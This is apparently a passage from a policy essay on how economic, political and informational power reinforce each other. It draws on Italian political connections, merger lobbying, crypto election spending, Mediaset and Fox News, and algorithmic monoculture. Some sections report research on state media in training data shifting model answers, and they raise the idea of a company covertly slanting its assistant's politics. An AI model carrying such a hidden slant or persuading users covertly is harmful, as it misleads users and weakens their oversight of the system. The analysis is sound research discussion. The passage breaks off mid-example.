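At first the loop reinforces itself, because a lead in technology brings protection and protection helps the leader get further ahead. But a leader that gets far enough ahead gains little from protection. Suppose the leader would make $100 million as a monopolist and $40 million against its rival. Protection is then worth $60 million to it, and with ρ at one third it pays the policymaker $20 million. If its lead later grows until it would make $120 million alone and $114 million against the rival, protection is worth only $6 million and the policymaker gets $2 million. She would do better to withdraw protection and let the rival catch up, so that the leader needs her again.

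The limit doesn't help consumers much. The leader foresees that it will lose protection if it gets too far ahead, so it stops investing just before that point. The market settles into a protected monopoly with stagnant technology, and investment is usually lower than if the policymaker had guaranteed the monopoly forever.

Foarta and colleagues see a similar pattern in the history of AT&T, although they don't claim a literal match. After its main telephone patents expired in 1893 and 1894, AT&T built a national network and bought up competitors until the government threatened an antitrust case. The 1913 settlement nominally restrained the company, but it put up barriers to new entrants and gave AT&T and the remaining independents regional monopolies. AT&T underinvested over the following decades, and by the 1970s New York and other large cities had serious network failures. When AT&T developed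 mobile phones and asked to be the only provider, regulators decided to allow two in each area.

The result depends on the policymaker having so few tools. In the model she can only offer or withhold protection, so a company that is far enough ahead no longer needs her. A real government can also sue a company, tax it or stop buying from it, which gives the government power over even the strongest company.

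### Italian companies that employ politicians

The best evidence that political connections change what companies earn comes from Italy, where local politicians can keep a job in a private company while in office. Akcigit, Baslandze and Lotti (2023), in *Connecting to Power*, combined records of firms, workers, patents, politicians and elections from 1993 to 2014. They counted a firm as connected in any year it employed at least one local politician. In their summary for Microeconomic Insights, also titled *Connecting to power*, they report that only 4.5% of firms in the average industry were connected, but these firms accounted for a third of employment.

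Relative to their size, the leading firms in each market employed the most politicians and produced the fewest patents. Akcigit and colleagues call this the "leadership paradox". Connected firms were more likely to survive, and their revenue and workforce grew faster, but their productivity didn't.

Successful firms may simply attract politicians, so the researchers used very close elections, as Fowler and colleagues did. They compared firms employing a politician from the side that narrowly won a local election with firms employing one from the side that narrowly lost. The firms on the winning side then grew larger, but productivity growth did not differ. Firms on the losing side did especially badly, so the gap partly reflects the harm of being connected to the losing side.

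Some of the gain went to the politicians, who earned significantly more than co-workers with similar observable characteristics. This premium rose with their political rank. This is unusually direct evidence that money from a political advantage reaches those who provide that advantage. The premium could also reflect abilities that the records don't show, if capable people both rise in politics and earn more.

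Connections may also keep competitors out. An earlier version of the study (Akcigit, Baslandze and Lotti, 2018) reports that fewer new firms entered the more connected industries, and that those that did were more likely to have connections themselves.

By one rough estimate, red tape costs Italy 4% of its output. Political connections help firms get around it, which raises output by 1.2%. But connected firms also have less need to innovate and are harder to displace, which lowers the present value of output by 3%. The last figure relies heavily on a model, since nobody can observe an Italy without connected firms.

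The history of these connections looks a little like captured democracy. After the "Clean Hands" corruption investigations of the early 1990s, Italy moved power to local governments, partly to protect politicians from undue influence. The share of large firms that employed a mayor or another senior local politician then rose sharply. But Italian bureaucracy was also getting less efficient, so firms might have wanted more help from politicians even without the reform.

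### Whether merged companies lobby more

*Political Power and Market Power* (Cowgill, Prat and Valletti, 2024) studied mergers among US companies from 1999 to 2017 to investigate whether a company buys more influence after policy makes it more dominant.

There is a theoretical reason to expect companies to lobby more after they merge. Suppose two cement makers could persuade the government to tax imported cement. If they compete, they will undercut each other's prices, and customers will get part of the benefit. If they merge, they can keep more of the benefit, which gives them a stronger reason to lobby for the tax.

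Cowgill and colleagues added together the merging firms' spending both before and after each merger, so that combining two budgets couldn't by itself raise the total. They first tracked this spending around the date of each merger, controlling for slower trends. They also used economy-wide waves of mergers, which affect some companies more than others for reasons that probably have little to do with their lobbying plans.

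After a merger, lobbying spending rose by about 15% to 35%, or $70,000 to $180,000 per half-year. The increase was larger for big companies and for mergers between companies in the same industry. Trade associations also lobbied more. Campaign contributions rose by only $4,000 to $10,000 per half-year, and in some versions of the analysis this increase could not be distinguished from zero.

Mergers also led some companies into politics for the first time. Only 8% of the companies lobbied at the start of the period. A merger raised the chance that a company would set up its first in-house lobbying team by about 1.5 to 2.1 percentage points, and companies that had set one up went on to lobby in 87% of the remaining half-years. A temporary gain in market power could therefore lead to lasting political activity.

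Cowgill and colleagues found little sign that lobbying increased before the mergers, as we would expect if the companies had lobbied only to get them approved. They also found no evidence that merged companies faced more political risk, which might have led them to lobby in self-defense. They cite a 2023 study by McCarty and Shahshahani that found no strong relationship between how concentrated an industry is and how concentrated its lobbying is. Mergers could still increase lobbying, because industries differ in many ways that have nothing to do with mergers, but the study makes it doubtful that market concentration explains much of the overall pattern of lobbying.

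In a summary for Harvard Law School's corporate governance forum, Cowgill, Prat and Valletti (2025) describe a feedback loop in which market power and political power strengthen each other. Their data show that merged companies spend more on influence, but not that the spending got them better rules or higher profits.

### The crypto industry from 2024 to 2026

The US cryptocurrency industry went round the whole circle in about two years, and most of it happened in public.

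In the 2024 elections the crypto industry's biggest target was Sherrod Brown, an Ohio Democrat who chaired the Senate Banking Committee and often criticised crypto. CryptoPotato's *Crypto PACs Lose Key Races After Spending Millions in Midterms* (2026) reports that the industry spent $40 million on the race, which Brown lost by 50.2% to 46.4%. Tim Scott, the committee's next chairman, publicly thanked the industry for helping to remove Brown, according to Crypto Valley Journal's *US Senate delays Crypto Market Structure Bill (CLARITY Act) to 2026* (2025). It is only an inference that the spending caused Brown's defeat. Donald Trump won Ohio by 11 points on the same day, so Brown might well have lost anyway.

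**Changes in regulation.** The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, policed crypto aggressively under President Biden. Under Trump, Paul Atkins, a former adviser to the industry, became its head and the approach changed radically, according to WYSO's *A Trump-backed crypto bill just suffered a bruising defeat in the Senate* (2026). In February 2025 the SEC dropped its lawsuit against Coinbase, a crypto exchange and one of the main funders of Fairshake, the industry's largest super PAC.

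Congress also passed the GENIUS Act, which set up licences for companies that issue stablecoins, crypto tokens designed to hold a steady value, usually one dollar. The bill failed its first Senate vote in May 2025, when Democrats demanded a ban on officials profiting from stablecoins, as ABA Banking Journal's *Stablecoin legislation hits roadblock in Senate* (2025) reported. The Senate passed a revised version in June, and Trump signed it in July. That month the House also passed the Clarity Act, a much broader bill, by 294 votes to 134.

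It is harder to show that election spending produced these changes. The president chooses the head of the SEC, and Fairshake stayed out of the 2024 presidential race, although several crypto executives supported Trump. Spending on congressional races is a more plausible cause of the votes in Congress, since legislators from both parties had seen what happened to Brown.

The politician who gained most clearly was Trump, who disclosed that he and his family made $1.4 billion from crypto ventures in 2025. Companies also gained from friendlier regulation, because SEC lawsuits are expensive and scare away customers and investors. But we can only infer how much of their profit came from regulation rather than from the price of Bitcoin or other factors.

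The crypto industry's PACs had about $260 million for the 2026 midterms and spent more than $170 million of it, according to *Crypto PACs spent $170 million on the midterms* (Grigera Naón, 2026). No public record shows that this money came from profits created by policy. Coinbase and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, two of the main funders of the PAC Fairshake, could have afforded their contributions without any change in the rules.

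#### Where the loop stalled

The industry's main goal was the Clarity Act. It would have divided oversight of crypto between the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), giving most of it to the CFTC, a far smaller agency. Critics thought the industry preferred the CFTC because it would be a weaker regulator, which the industry denied. On September 15, 2026, the bill got 49 votes in the Senate, short of the 60 it needed to advance. All the Democrats and four Republicans voted against it.

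One obstacle was that many Democrats wanted stronger rules against officials profiting from crypto. Republicans offered to ban elected federal officials from issuing their own coins, but a Justice Department led by Trump's former lawyer would have enforced the ethics clause. Concern grew after Trump disclosed the $1.4 billion, so a gain from the loop helped turn votes against the bill.

Banks were also an obstacle to the bill, which would have let crypto companies pay interest to people who held stablecoins. Community banks feared that customers would move their deposits. Crypto companies would have gained at the banks' expense, a conflict like the one between coal and renewables in Kang's study of energy lobbying.

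The elections then went badly for the industry. Brown ran for Ohio's other Senate seat and won by 49.7% to 45.5%, even though crypto groups had spent more than $64 million against him, according to CryptoPotato. That was $24 million more than in 2024, and he did 8 points better. In an early count of twelve competitive races, the side backed by crypto and AI super PACs had lost nine (White, 2026, *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*). The PACs had spent $74.7 million on the losing side in these races and $28.3 million on the winning side. Their candidates did much better in safe seats, but *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) points out that they would have won those anyway.

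Still, the money may have had an effect despite the lost election. During the campaign Brown told the New York Times that crypto had a role in the economy, a softer line than he had taken as committee chairman. He may have changed his mind or hoped to attract fewer attacks. He also promised to take on what he called the "crypto/data center crowd", so any softening was limited.

The industry could also get new rules from regulators. The SEC has proposed rules for selling crypto assets, and the heads of both agencies have promised to keep writing rules without Congress, as National Law Review's *Senate Fails to Advance CLARITY Act* (2026) describes. The next administration could reverse such rules more easily than a law, which makes them worth less to the industry but also gives it a reason to keep spending on elections.

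Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027. MeriTalk's *House Democrats See Path to Reviving CLARITY Act in 2027* (2026) reports that House Democrats Steven Horsford and Josh Gottheimer hope to agree on a new version of the bill with stronger ethics rules. If they succeed, the industry could get much of what it wanted from Democrats, even though it spent $64 million trying to defeat the party's Senate candidate in Ohio.

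### When the state punishes a company

The state can also use its power over companies' income against them. In February 2026 the US Defense Department demanded that Anthropic let the military use its AI model Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. On February 27 Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk", a label intended for suppliers that might expose the military to sabotage by an adversary. Anthropic stood to lose its government contracts and business with military contractors.

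The same day, its competitor OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the department's classified networks. OpenAI said the agreement also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force.

Anthropic sued, and in March Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, temporarily blocked the measures. She found that Anthropic was likely to prove the government had retaliated against it for speaking publicly about the dispute. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation made under a different law. The government argued that a private company shouldn't decide how the military uses technology it has bought.

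This case is better documented than most cases of a government punishing a company for its conduct, because officials announced their reasons and a judge examined them. It doesn't fit the Medici circle very well, since wealth didn't protect the company. But it could still reinforce the circle, because a company that sees the government blacklist a competitor has a reason to pay for political allies, even if it wants no favours, and to drop restrictions that officials dislike. There is no direct evidence yet of how many AI companies have reacted this way.

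State leverage of this kind also doesn't necessarily improve alignment. When a government forces a company to obey, the company serves the public better only if the government itself serves the public.

### Measuring the whole circle

Akcigit and colleagues measured how political connections affect companies, and Cowgill and colleagues measured how mergers affect lobbying. Together, these studies don't establish that the loop amplifies. The first covers Italian firms that employ local politicians, while the second covers American firms that lobby the federal government. Even if both links were strong in the same country, the effects could shrink with each pass around the loop until they died out.

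For spending alone, the loop gain is

(extra profit per extra dollar of influence) × (extra dollars of influence per extra dollar of profit).

Suppose an extra dollar of lobbying earns a company $20 in profit, and the company spends 2 cents of each extra dollar of profit on politics. Each extra dollar of lobbying then leads to another 40 cents of political spending, so the effect shrinks with each round. It would grow only if the company spent more than 5 cents of each extra dollar of profit on politics.

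The first number has to be the return on the last dollar a company spends, which may be far lower than the average return. If companies lobby until another dollar brings in only one more dollar, as Kang assumed, the loop could amplify through spending alone only if they put all of their extra profit into politics, and none of them put in nearly that much. A runaway loop would then have to work mostly through something else, such as the disappearance of competitors who would have lobbied on the other side, or the government's growing dependence on a few investors.

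To measure the whole loop, researchers would have to start with a political change that companies didn't cause, then follow the same companies to trace its effect on policy, profits and later political spending. The Italian records might allow a version of this, by showing whether firms on the winning side of a close election go on to hire more politicians than firms on the losing side, and whether the gap widens or closes after the next election. Researchers would also have to account for the opposition that success provokes from competitors, such as the community banks, and from legislators who object to who is getting rich.

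## How control of information feeds money and power

Most people learn secondhand that a factory is polluting a river, or that an official took the factory's money. They read about it, see it on television, or ask an AI model. So they depend on the information system to notice when the economy or the state is failing them.

The information system also helps form the preferences people use to judge failure. The full version of *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) points out that culture shapes what people want as well as reflecting it. Many earlier societies, for example, would have found the modern Western ideal of individual freedom wrong or incomprehensible.

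This creates a problem for defining misalignment as a gap between outcomes and what people want. A government can close the gap by cleaning a polluted river, but the gap also closes if people stop minding the pollution. In a survey, the second case would look like better alignment. Kulveit and colleagues think we can still compare how different cultures affect people's welfare. One way is to use measures that don't depend on current tastes, such as health or literacy.

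### Owners and advertisers

A company can influence what people hear by buying a newspaper or platform, or paying for advertising. The tobacco industry spent decades influencing government policy and public attitudes to smoking. Kulveit and colleagues note that most of the largest social media sites belong to companies that invest heavily in advanced AI. Much of the public argument about whether AI companies are too powerful therefore takes place on sites that those companies own.

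Owners don't always use this power. Research on American newspapers found that an owner's politics had little to do with a paper's slant, but this may not be true of television. *Bias in Cable News* (Martin and Yurukoglu, 2017) estimated the slant of the three main US cable news channels from their transcripts, then calculated which slant would have attracted the most viewers. For all three channels, that slant was close to the political centre. Fox News was well to the right of it, near the position that would win the most votes for Republican candidates. By 2008, moving to the centre would have added about 35 minutes to its average weekly viewing time of roughly an hour.

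This doesn't prove that the channel's owners gave up profit for votes. In 2015, Fox News got 64% of its revenue from fees paid by cable companies, which may pay more for a distinctive channel. Advertisers may also prefer a smaller but richer audience.

Advertisers' influence is harder to observe. Suppose a car dealer buys a fifth of the advertising in a local newspaper, and the editor decides not to investigate complaints about its cars for fear of losing that business. Readers cannot tell that a story is missing, and because the dealer never had to ask, there are few records of its influence. The same is true when a government acts out of fear of losing investment.

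### States

Governments fund some media, ban others and decide who may broadcast. They can also secretly pay for favourable coverage, as Peru's government did in the 1990s.

A media company can gain a lot from a single legal decision, as happened in Italy. *The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV* (Durante, Pinotti and Tesei, 2019) studies Mediaset, the television network that the businessman Silvio Berlusconi built in the 1980s. Italian law banned private television until 1976 and then allowed only local stations. Berlusconi and his competitors got round this by having many local stations show the same programmes at the same time. The Constitutional Court ruled such arrangements illegal in 1981, and in October 1984 prosecutors demanded that Mediaset disconnect its transmitters. Prime minister Bettino Craxi, Berlusconi's longtime political sponsor, then issued an emergency decree removing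 the restrictions.

Mediaset's signal reached about half the population in 1985 and 87% in 1987, by which time the company led the Italian advertising market. A 1990 law largely confirmed the decree and limited new licences for competitors.

In 1992 and 1993 corruption scandals destroyed the parties that had governed Italy. The left, which had long criticised Mediaset's dominance and wanted to reform the media industry, now had a good chance of winning the next election. According to Durante and colleagues, Berlusconi decided to run because he feared a left-wing victory. He founded the party Forza Italia in December 1993 and became prime minister the next year. In this loop, a politician's favour led to a company's profits and audience, and then to its owner's political career.

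#### State media in AI training data

States can also influence AI models they don't own or regulate. Language models learn from text, much of it from the open web. Good journalism is increasingly behind paywalls, while governments publish their material for free. A government that also censors its critics removes text that might have balanced its own.

For *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected about 530,000 Chinese newspaper articles that followed scripts from the central government, and nearly 200,000 more from an app that teaches users the political ideas of Xi Jinping. They then searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open collection of text used to train language models, for documents that shared long passages with these articles.

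The Chinese collection contained 3.1 million such documents, or 1.64% of the total, about 41 times the number from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from about 3% to 24%, depending on the search term. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so a developer who excluded those sites would still collect most of the material.

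AI companies don't publish exactly what they train their models on, so the researchers tested commercial models for traces of the state material. They took 20-word phrases typical of that material and gave the models the first ten words of each. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases correctly, at least as often as they completed common phrases from the Chinese web, so the phrases were probably in their training data.

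To test whether such text changes a model's answers, Waight and colleagues gave Llama 2, a small model with public weights, extra training on Chinese documents. After only 6,400 scripted articles, almost 80% of its answers in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than the original model's. Unscripted state-controlled news from the same dates and on the same topics had a weaker effect, which suggests that the scripts themselves mattered. Commercial models also gave more favourable answers about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English.

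The last part of the study covered 37 countries that each have at least 70% of a language's speakers. Models described governments more favourably in the languages of countries with less media freedom. This is only a correlation, and Waight and colleagues accept that each finding could have another explanation. Together, though, the findings make a strong case that state media affects what models write. The researchers think this influence has been mostly unintentional so far, but governments now have a reason to seek it.

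The problem may be worse in languages with little text online. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which introduces a dataset of 118 million state media articles, reports that state media makes up as much as 17.8% of web data in Uyghur. In English, outlets whose content governments control produced 39% of the state-media pages in web collections in 2013 and 93% in 2025. These English figures don't measure how much of all English text online comes from state media.

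Developers can filter some of this out. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes screening a language model's Russian-language data for state propaganda. It argues that on some topics Russian text mostly repeats the official view because the law suppresses the alternatives. It also cites EU bans on Russian state outlets and a list of restricted sites from Latvia's media regulator. The screening is sensible, but it partly replaces one government's influence on the data with the judgement of other governments.

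### How much television moves votes

Republicans are more likely to watch Fox News in the first place, so comparing its viewers with non-viewers can't show how the channel affects them. Martin and Yurukoglu used differences in its channel number instead. People watch a channel more when it has a low number, and cable companies gave Fox News different numbers in different places, often depending on when they upgraded their equipment.

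A lower cable channel number (by one standard deviation) led people to watch about 2.5 more minutes of Fox News a week. Among the people who watched more because of the number, those minutes raised the Republican share of the presidential vote by 0.3 percentage points. The channel numbers didn't predict how counties had voted in 1996, before Fox News spread. They also didn't predict how much satellite customers watched it, which makes sense because satellite companies used the same numbers nationwide. An extra 2.5 minutes a week of MSNBC, a more liberal channel, had no clear effect.

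Martin and Yurukoglu then used a model of viewers and voters to estimate that, without Fox News on cable, the Republican share of the vote would have been 0.46 points lower in 2000, 3.59 points lower in 2004 and 6.34 points lower in 2008. The effect grew because the audience roughly doubled and the channel moved further right.

The estimate for 2000 is fairly close to the 0.26 to 0.36 points from an older method, which compares places that had Fox News with places that didn't. That method can't be used to check the later estimates, because almost every cable customer had the channel by 2008. The later estimates depend on a model that extends the effect of a few extra minutes of viewing to an audience that watched for about an hour a week on average. They are good evidence that the channel's influence grew, but weaker evidence that it reached six points.

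The same model suggests that ownership matters. If Fox News had chosen its slant purely to help one party, the 2008 vote could have differed by up to 16 points depending on which party it chose. If one owner had controlled all three channels, the difference could have been up to 29 points. These are worst cases because they assume an owner who cares only about votes.

A slanted channel also sets off a reinforcing loop in its audience, because viewers move towards its views, which makes them like the channel more and watch more of it. Martin and Yurukoglu simulated this loop for 10,000 viewers over ten years, and an index of political polarisation rose by only about 2.5%, from 0.279 to 0.286. The index would reach 0.591 if every moderate Democrat and Republican moved out to the middle of their own party. The simulated rise was similar to the small and uncertain rise among the American public,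 while polarisation in the House of Representatives grew more than ten times as fast. The simulated loop is therefore too weak to explain what happened in Congress.

#### The effects of Mediaset

Mediaset showed no news programmes until 1991. In the 1980s it broadcast mostly soap operas, action dramas, cartoons, quizzes and sport, so it is a good test of whether entertainment alone can affect politics.

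Durante and colleagues calculated how strong Mediaset's signal was in each Italian municipality in 1985, and how strong it would have been without hills and mountains in the way. They then compared places in the same electoral district and local labour market whose reception differed because of the terrain. In 1994, places with early access gave Forza Italia about one percentage point more of the vote. The gap lasted for five elections, until 2008. This is surprisingly long, because nearly all of Italy could watch Mediaset by 1990, so the places with early access had only a few extra years of light entertainment.

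The effect was close to 10 points among people who first got access before the age of 10 or at 55 and over. These groups watched the most television, but they seem to have changed for different reasons. The children did worse on literacy and numeracy tests as adults and were less interested in politics. Forza Italia was most popular among less educated and less engaged voters. The older viewers became attached to the network and later watched its news, which strongly favoured Berlusconi.

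In 2013 the gap in support for Berlusconi's party disappeared, but places with early access now gave more votes to the Five Star Movement, a new populist party led by a former comedian. Television seems to have made people more open to a style of politics rather than loyal to one man. Angelucci and De Sio (2023), in *The Cultural (Even More Than Political) Legacy of Entertainment TV*, put more weight on the values the programmes spread. They argue that concern about media pluralism should extend to entertainment as well as news. Rules requiring balanced news would have done nothing about Mediaset's programmes in the 1980s.

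### Persuasion by AI

Unlike a television channel, which shows everyone the same programme, an AI model can respond to each person's objections. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes an experiment in which about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models on more than 19,000 people and found the models more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok was the least.

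AI can also be more persuasive than highly skilled people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI model, and then rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, were paid to research them, and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. They moved opinion 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral topic did, and AI moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

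The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. This helped only slightly, if at all, and the AI still led by 4.1 points. The lead disappeared when the AI had to write at human speed and length. It normally wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. So the AI's advantage came mainly from how much information it could supply in a conversation, which anyone who can pay for a chatbot can buy.

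*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that conversations with AI had sizeable effects on political behaviour as well as attitudes.

These experiments probably overstate what a campaign could achieve, because the participants had agreed to have the conversation, whereas voters can ignore a campaign's messages. A rival campaign can also use AI. If both sides have equally good models and reach the same people, much of the effect should cancel out, as it does when two lobbies oppose each other. Even light teaching about AI can help people resist persuasion by AI, according to *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026).

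A company that runs a popular AI assistant already has people's attention. It could make the assistant favour one side without telling anyone, and users might not notice. It is unclear how much this would change people's opinions. Hackenburg and colleagues tested AI that tried to persuade people in a single conversation, typically about 14 minutes long, whereas a hidden slant would reach users a little at a time over months of ordinary use.

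Waight and colleagues showed that state media in training data can change a model's answers, but their studies didn't measure whether those answers change citizens' opinions. The effect on each person may well be small, because a model that repeats a government's view of itself isn't trained to persuade people of it, and the subject comes up only occasionally.

However, small effects can matter if they reach a whole country and all push in the same direction. Early access to Mediaset raised Forza Italia's vote by only about one percentage point, but Berlusconi's coalition lost the 1996 and 2006 elections by narrow margins. Experiments on single conversations also can't measure what happens to children who grow up asking the same assistant about everything. In Italy, the effect on people who had watched Mediaset as children was about ten times the average.

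### What people buy and what work they respect

Information affects the economy by changing what people spend their money on. In the last experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate their own money to Save the Children. Durante and colleagues review earlier research which found that television and advertising can have lasting effects on what people buy, on civic engagement and on attitudes to women.

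Culture also affects which jobs people want and which they look down on. Kulveit and colleagues note that a society that admires entrepreneurs will have a different economy from one that values long-term employment, and that a new stigma against an industry could stop it from recruiting talented people. Hospitals would find it harder to replace nurses if many engineers thought it shameful to automate a nurse's job, and easier if people came to see human nurses as an old-fashioned luxury. In the second case, nurses would also have less support when they went on strike.

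It is hard to say how strong this link is. An experiment can measure a donation after one conversation, but attitudes to work change over decades, along with wages, technology and education.

### Whether misaligned culture spreads to the rest

*Memetic Capture*, the policy paper that treats culture as the start of a loop through all three systems, argues that cultural misalignment is especially dangerous because it is hard to notice. People notice when they can't find work or when their votes stop counting. But if AI gradually changes what they find meaningful or worth protecting, they will feel as though they have changed their own minds. Boycotts, elections and public consultations won't help much, because they rely on people objecting.

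The Mediaset study partly supports this. A child watching cartoons in 1985 couldn't have known that the network would affect their numeracy or their vote, but researchers could later detect the harm with tests that didn't depend on whether viewers liked what they had watched.

Researchers could measure Mediaset's effects only because some parts of Italy received it years before others, which gave them groups to compare. AI models usually become available in many countries at once, so their effects on culture may be much harder to measure. Differences between languages, which Waight and colleagues used, are one of the few comparisons left. Developers or governments could create others by introducing some features in a few regions first.

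The contrast with the economy and politics is also less sharp than the paper suggests. People can lose political influence without noticing, for example when a government drops a tax because it fears that companies will leave. And if news coverage is poor, they may not find out why their wages are falling.

The claim that the spiral begins with culture fits the evidence less well. In Italy, a businessman found a way round the law and a prime minister protected him before viewers changed. In China, the state acts first, and its text then reaches AI models. Culture can still be an important part of a loop without starting it, and a loop could start in any of the three systems.

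The argument also holds only if each step is strong enough. Suppose slanted media moves the vote by one point, and that this is enough to change the government in one election in twenty. The new government would still have to regulate AI differently, and the new rules would have to change culture. This example understates the effect somewhat, because public opinion also influences politicians who stay in office.

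### Who controls culture if machines produce it

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, is sceptical that people would lose control of culture even if AI produced most of it. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he argues that people will still account for most of the demand for culture as long as they have much more money than AI systems do. An ideology that called for human extinction, for example, would sell badly because people have a strong instinct to stay alive.

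Davidson accepts that AI may exploit psychological weaknesses, as he thinks TikTok already does. But he expects this to be corrected as people who are harmred visibly do badly and lose status, and others copy those who choose better content and do well. He doesn't consider this argument conclusive, and it leaves out the possibility that the AI systems are themselves misaligned.

Kulveit replied that this treats customers' preferences as fixed, when culture largely forms them. On this view, whoever produces most of the culture also influences what customers want to buy. Producers don't need to be rich, since someone with very little money can write posts that change what a billionaire believes. Davidson answered that people would own and control the AI systems that produce culture. But owners often sell whatever makes money, as clickbait shows, so their control doesn't guarantee that the product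 is good for anyone.

The television studies suggest that both of them are partly right. In the cable news model, viewers prefer channels that share their views, so if Fox News had moved further right, it would have lost so many liberal viewers that its total influence on elections would have fallen. When Martin and Yurukoglu removed this preference from the simulation, viewers of all kinds watched Fox News and the whole population moved to the right. Customers' tastes do restrain producers, as Davidson expects, but they mainly protect people who already disagree with a channel. People who agree with it keep watching, and their views become more extreme.

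Mediaset is a harder case for Davidson's argument. Viewers weren't forced to watch it, and its popularity made it rich. Yet its effect on voting lasted for at least 14 years after Berlusconi first ran for office. Copying successful people works best when everyone can see the harm, as with someone who can't put down their phone, and less well when the harm is a slightly lower score on a numeracy test twenty years later. Young children also don't choose their media by comparing how other people's lives turned out.

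Davidson describes a way the correction could fail. People who profit from handing decisions to AI might adopt beliefs that justify doing so, and might prefer AI systems that play down what they are losing. Customers would then pay for the culture that disempowers them. This is close to Kulveit's argument, although Davidson finds it less convincing than the risk that a small group of people will take power.

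Davidson's view also depends on who the customers are. He expects that people will no longer earn wages and a small fraction of them will own most of the capital. Unless governments redistribute income, most people would then have little to spend, and culture shaped by spending would reflect the tastes of that small group.

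## How shared AI models and incentives make failures coincide

A common cause can make firms, ministries and newsrooms all depend less on people, even if none of them influences the others. If they also buy the same AI model, its mistakes can appear in all three at once.

### The incentive to replace people

Suppose two insurers each pay staff $20 to process a claim, and one switches to an AI system that does it for $5. That insurer can cut its prices, and the other then has to switch too or lose customers, even if its managers would rather keep their staff. Kulveit and colleagues expect the same pressure to reduce oversight, because checking every AI decision slows a firm down. Employers also have to pay social security contributions and meet safety standards for human workers, but have few comparable costs for AI systems. People who expect AI to take over a job have less reason to train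 for it, which makes AI even more attractive to employers.

Kulveit and colleagues name rivalry between countries, tight budgets and the wish for control as the main pressures on ministries, which have no customers to lose. An AI system that does what its operators want won't take bribes or refuse an order on grounds of conscience. In media and social life, AI is cheap, adapts to each person and can keep responding for as long as they want. As more of culture passes through AI, people who avoid it miss more of what other people are talking about.

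Each of these changes weakens implicit alignment, since an insurer, a ministry or a news site that needs fewer staff has less reason to worry about losing them. Kulveit and colleagues compare governments that raise little tax from wages to oil states, which depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) points out that people can lose control of things they care about without any AI gaining it.

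Early examples exist in all three systems. Companies already use software that reduces each résumé to a score (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*). The US Defense Department has an agreement with OpenAI to supply AI models for its classified networks. In the information system, some people describe AI models as close friends, and many use them to draft and polish their writing.

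AI use is already high among large companies. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz surveyed 100 executives at companies with revenue of at least $500 million about their plans for 2026. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI but Anthropic is gaining fast*, 78% of the companies used OpenAI's models for real work rather than just testing, and 44% used Anthropic's. An undated count of card payments in SaaStr's *OpenAI vs Anthropic* found that 44.5% of US businesses paid for AI, but it missed AI bought through larger software contracts.

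These figures give the number of companies that use AI, but implicit alignment depends on how much work people have stopped doing. A company that uses AI to draft emails still needs its staff. The figures also don't cover ministries or broadcasters. If those adopted AI ten years after companies did, voters would have time to respond to the changes in the economy. The incentive to adopt AI is probably weakest in government, except in defence, because no competitor can put a slow tax office out of business.

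### A few suppliers

Three companies supply most of the AI models that businesses pay for.

| Survey | Measure | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a16z | Expected share of spending, 2026 | 53% | 18% | 18% | 89% |
| Menlo Ventures | Share of business use, 2025 | 27% | 40% | 21% | 88% |

The second row comes from Aigazine's *Anthropic captures 40% of enterprise LLM market*, a secondhand report. The two surveys measure different things, but each also puts first a company that its sponsor has invested in (OpenAI for a16z, Anthropic for Menlo Ventures). The surveys agree closely on the total.

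The market leader can change quickly without the market becoming less concentrated. OpenAI's share of the business market fell from half at the end of 2023 to a quarter by mid-2025, according to Menlo Ventures' *Change in Enterprise LLM API Market Share*, but most of what it lost went to the other two companies. The three had 77% between them in mid-2025, and by Menlo's figures the market became more concentrated that year even as OpenAI lost the lead.

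Many companies buy AI models from more than one supplier. In the a16z survey, 78% used OpenAI and 44% used Anthropic, which adds up to 122%, so at least 22% must have used both. A second supplier helps if the first has an outage, but it helps against bad decisions only if the two models make different mistakes.

### How a better algorithm can leave everyone worse off

Algorithmic monoculture means that many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The name comes from farming, where a single disease can destroy the whole harvest if everyone plants the same crop. Kleinberg and Raghavan's *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) proved that monoculture can do harm even when no such disaster strikes.

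In one model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool, in random order. Each firm ranks the applicants using either its own recruiter or a shared algorithm, and hires the highest-ranked person still available. The algorithm is more accurate than a recruiter, but if both firms use it, they get the same ranking, and the second firm to hire gets the algorithm's second choice.

Suppose there are three applicants, one excellent and two mediocre. A recruiter ranks the excellent applicant first 50% of the time, second 25% and last 25%. The algorithm ranks her first 60% of the time, second 20% and last 20%.

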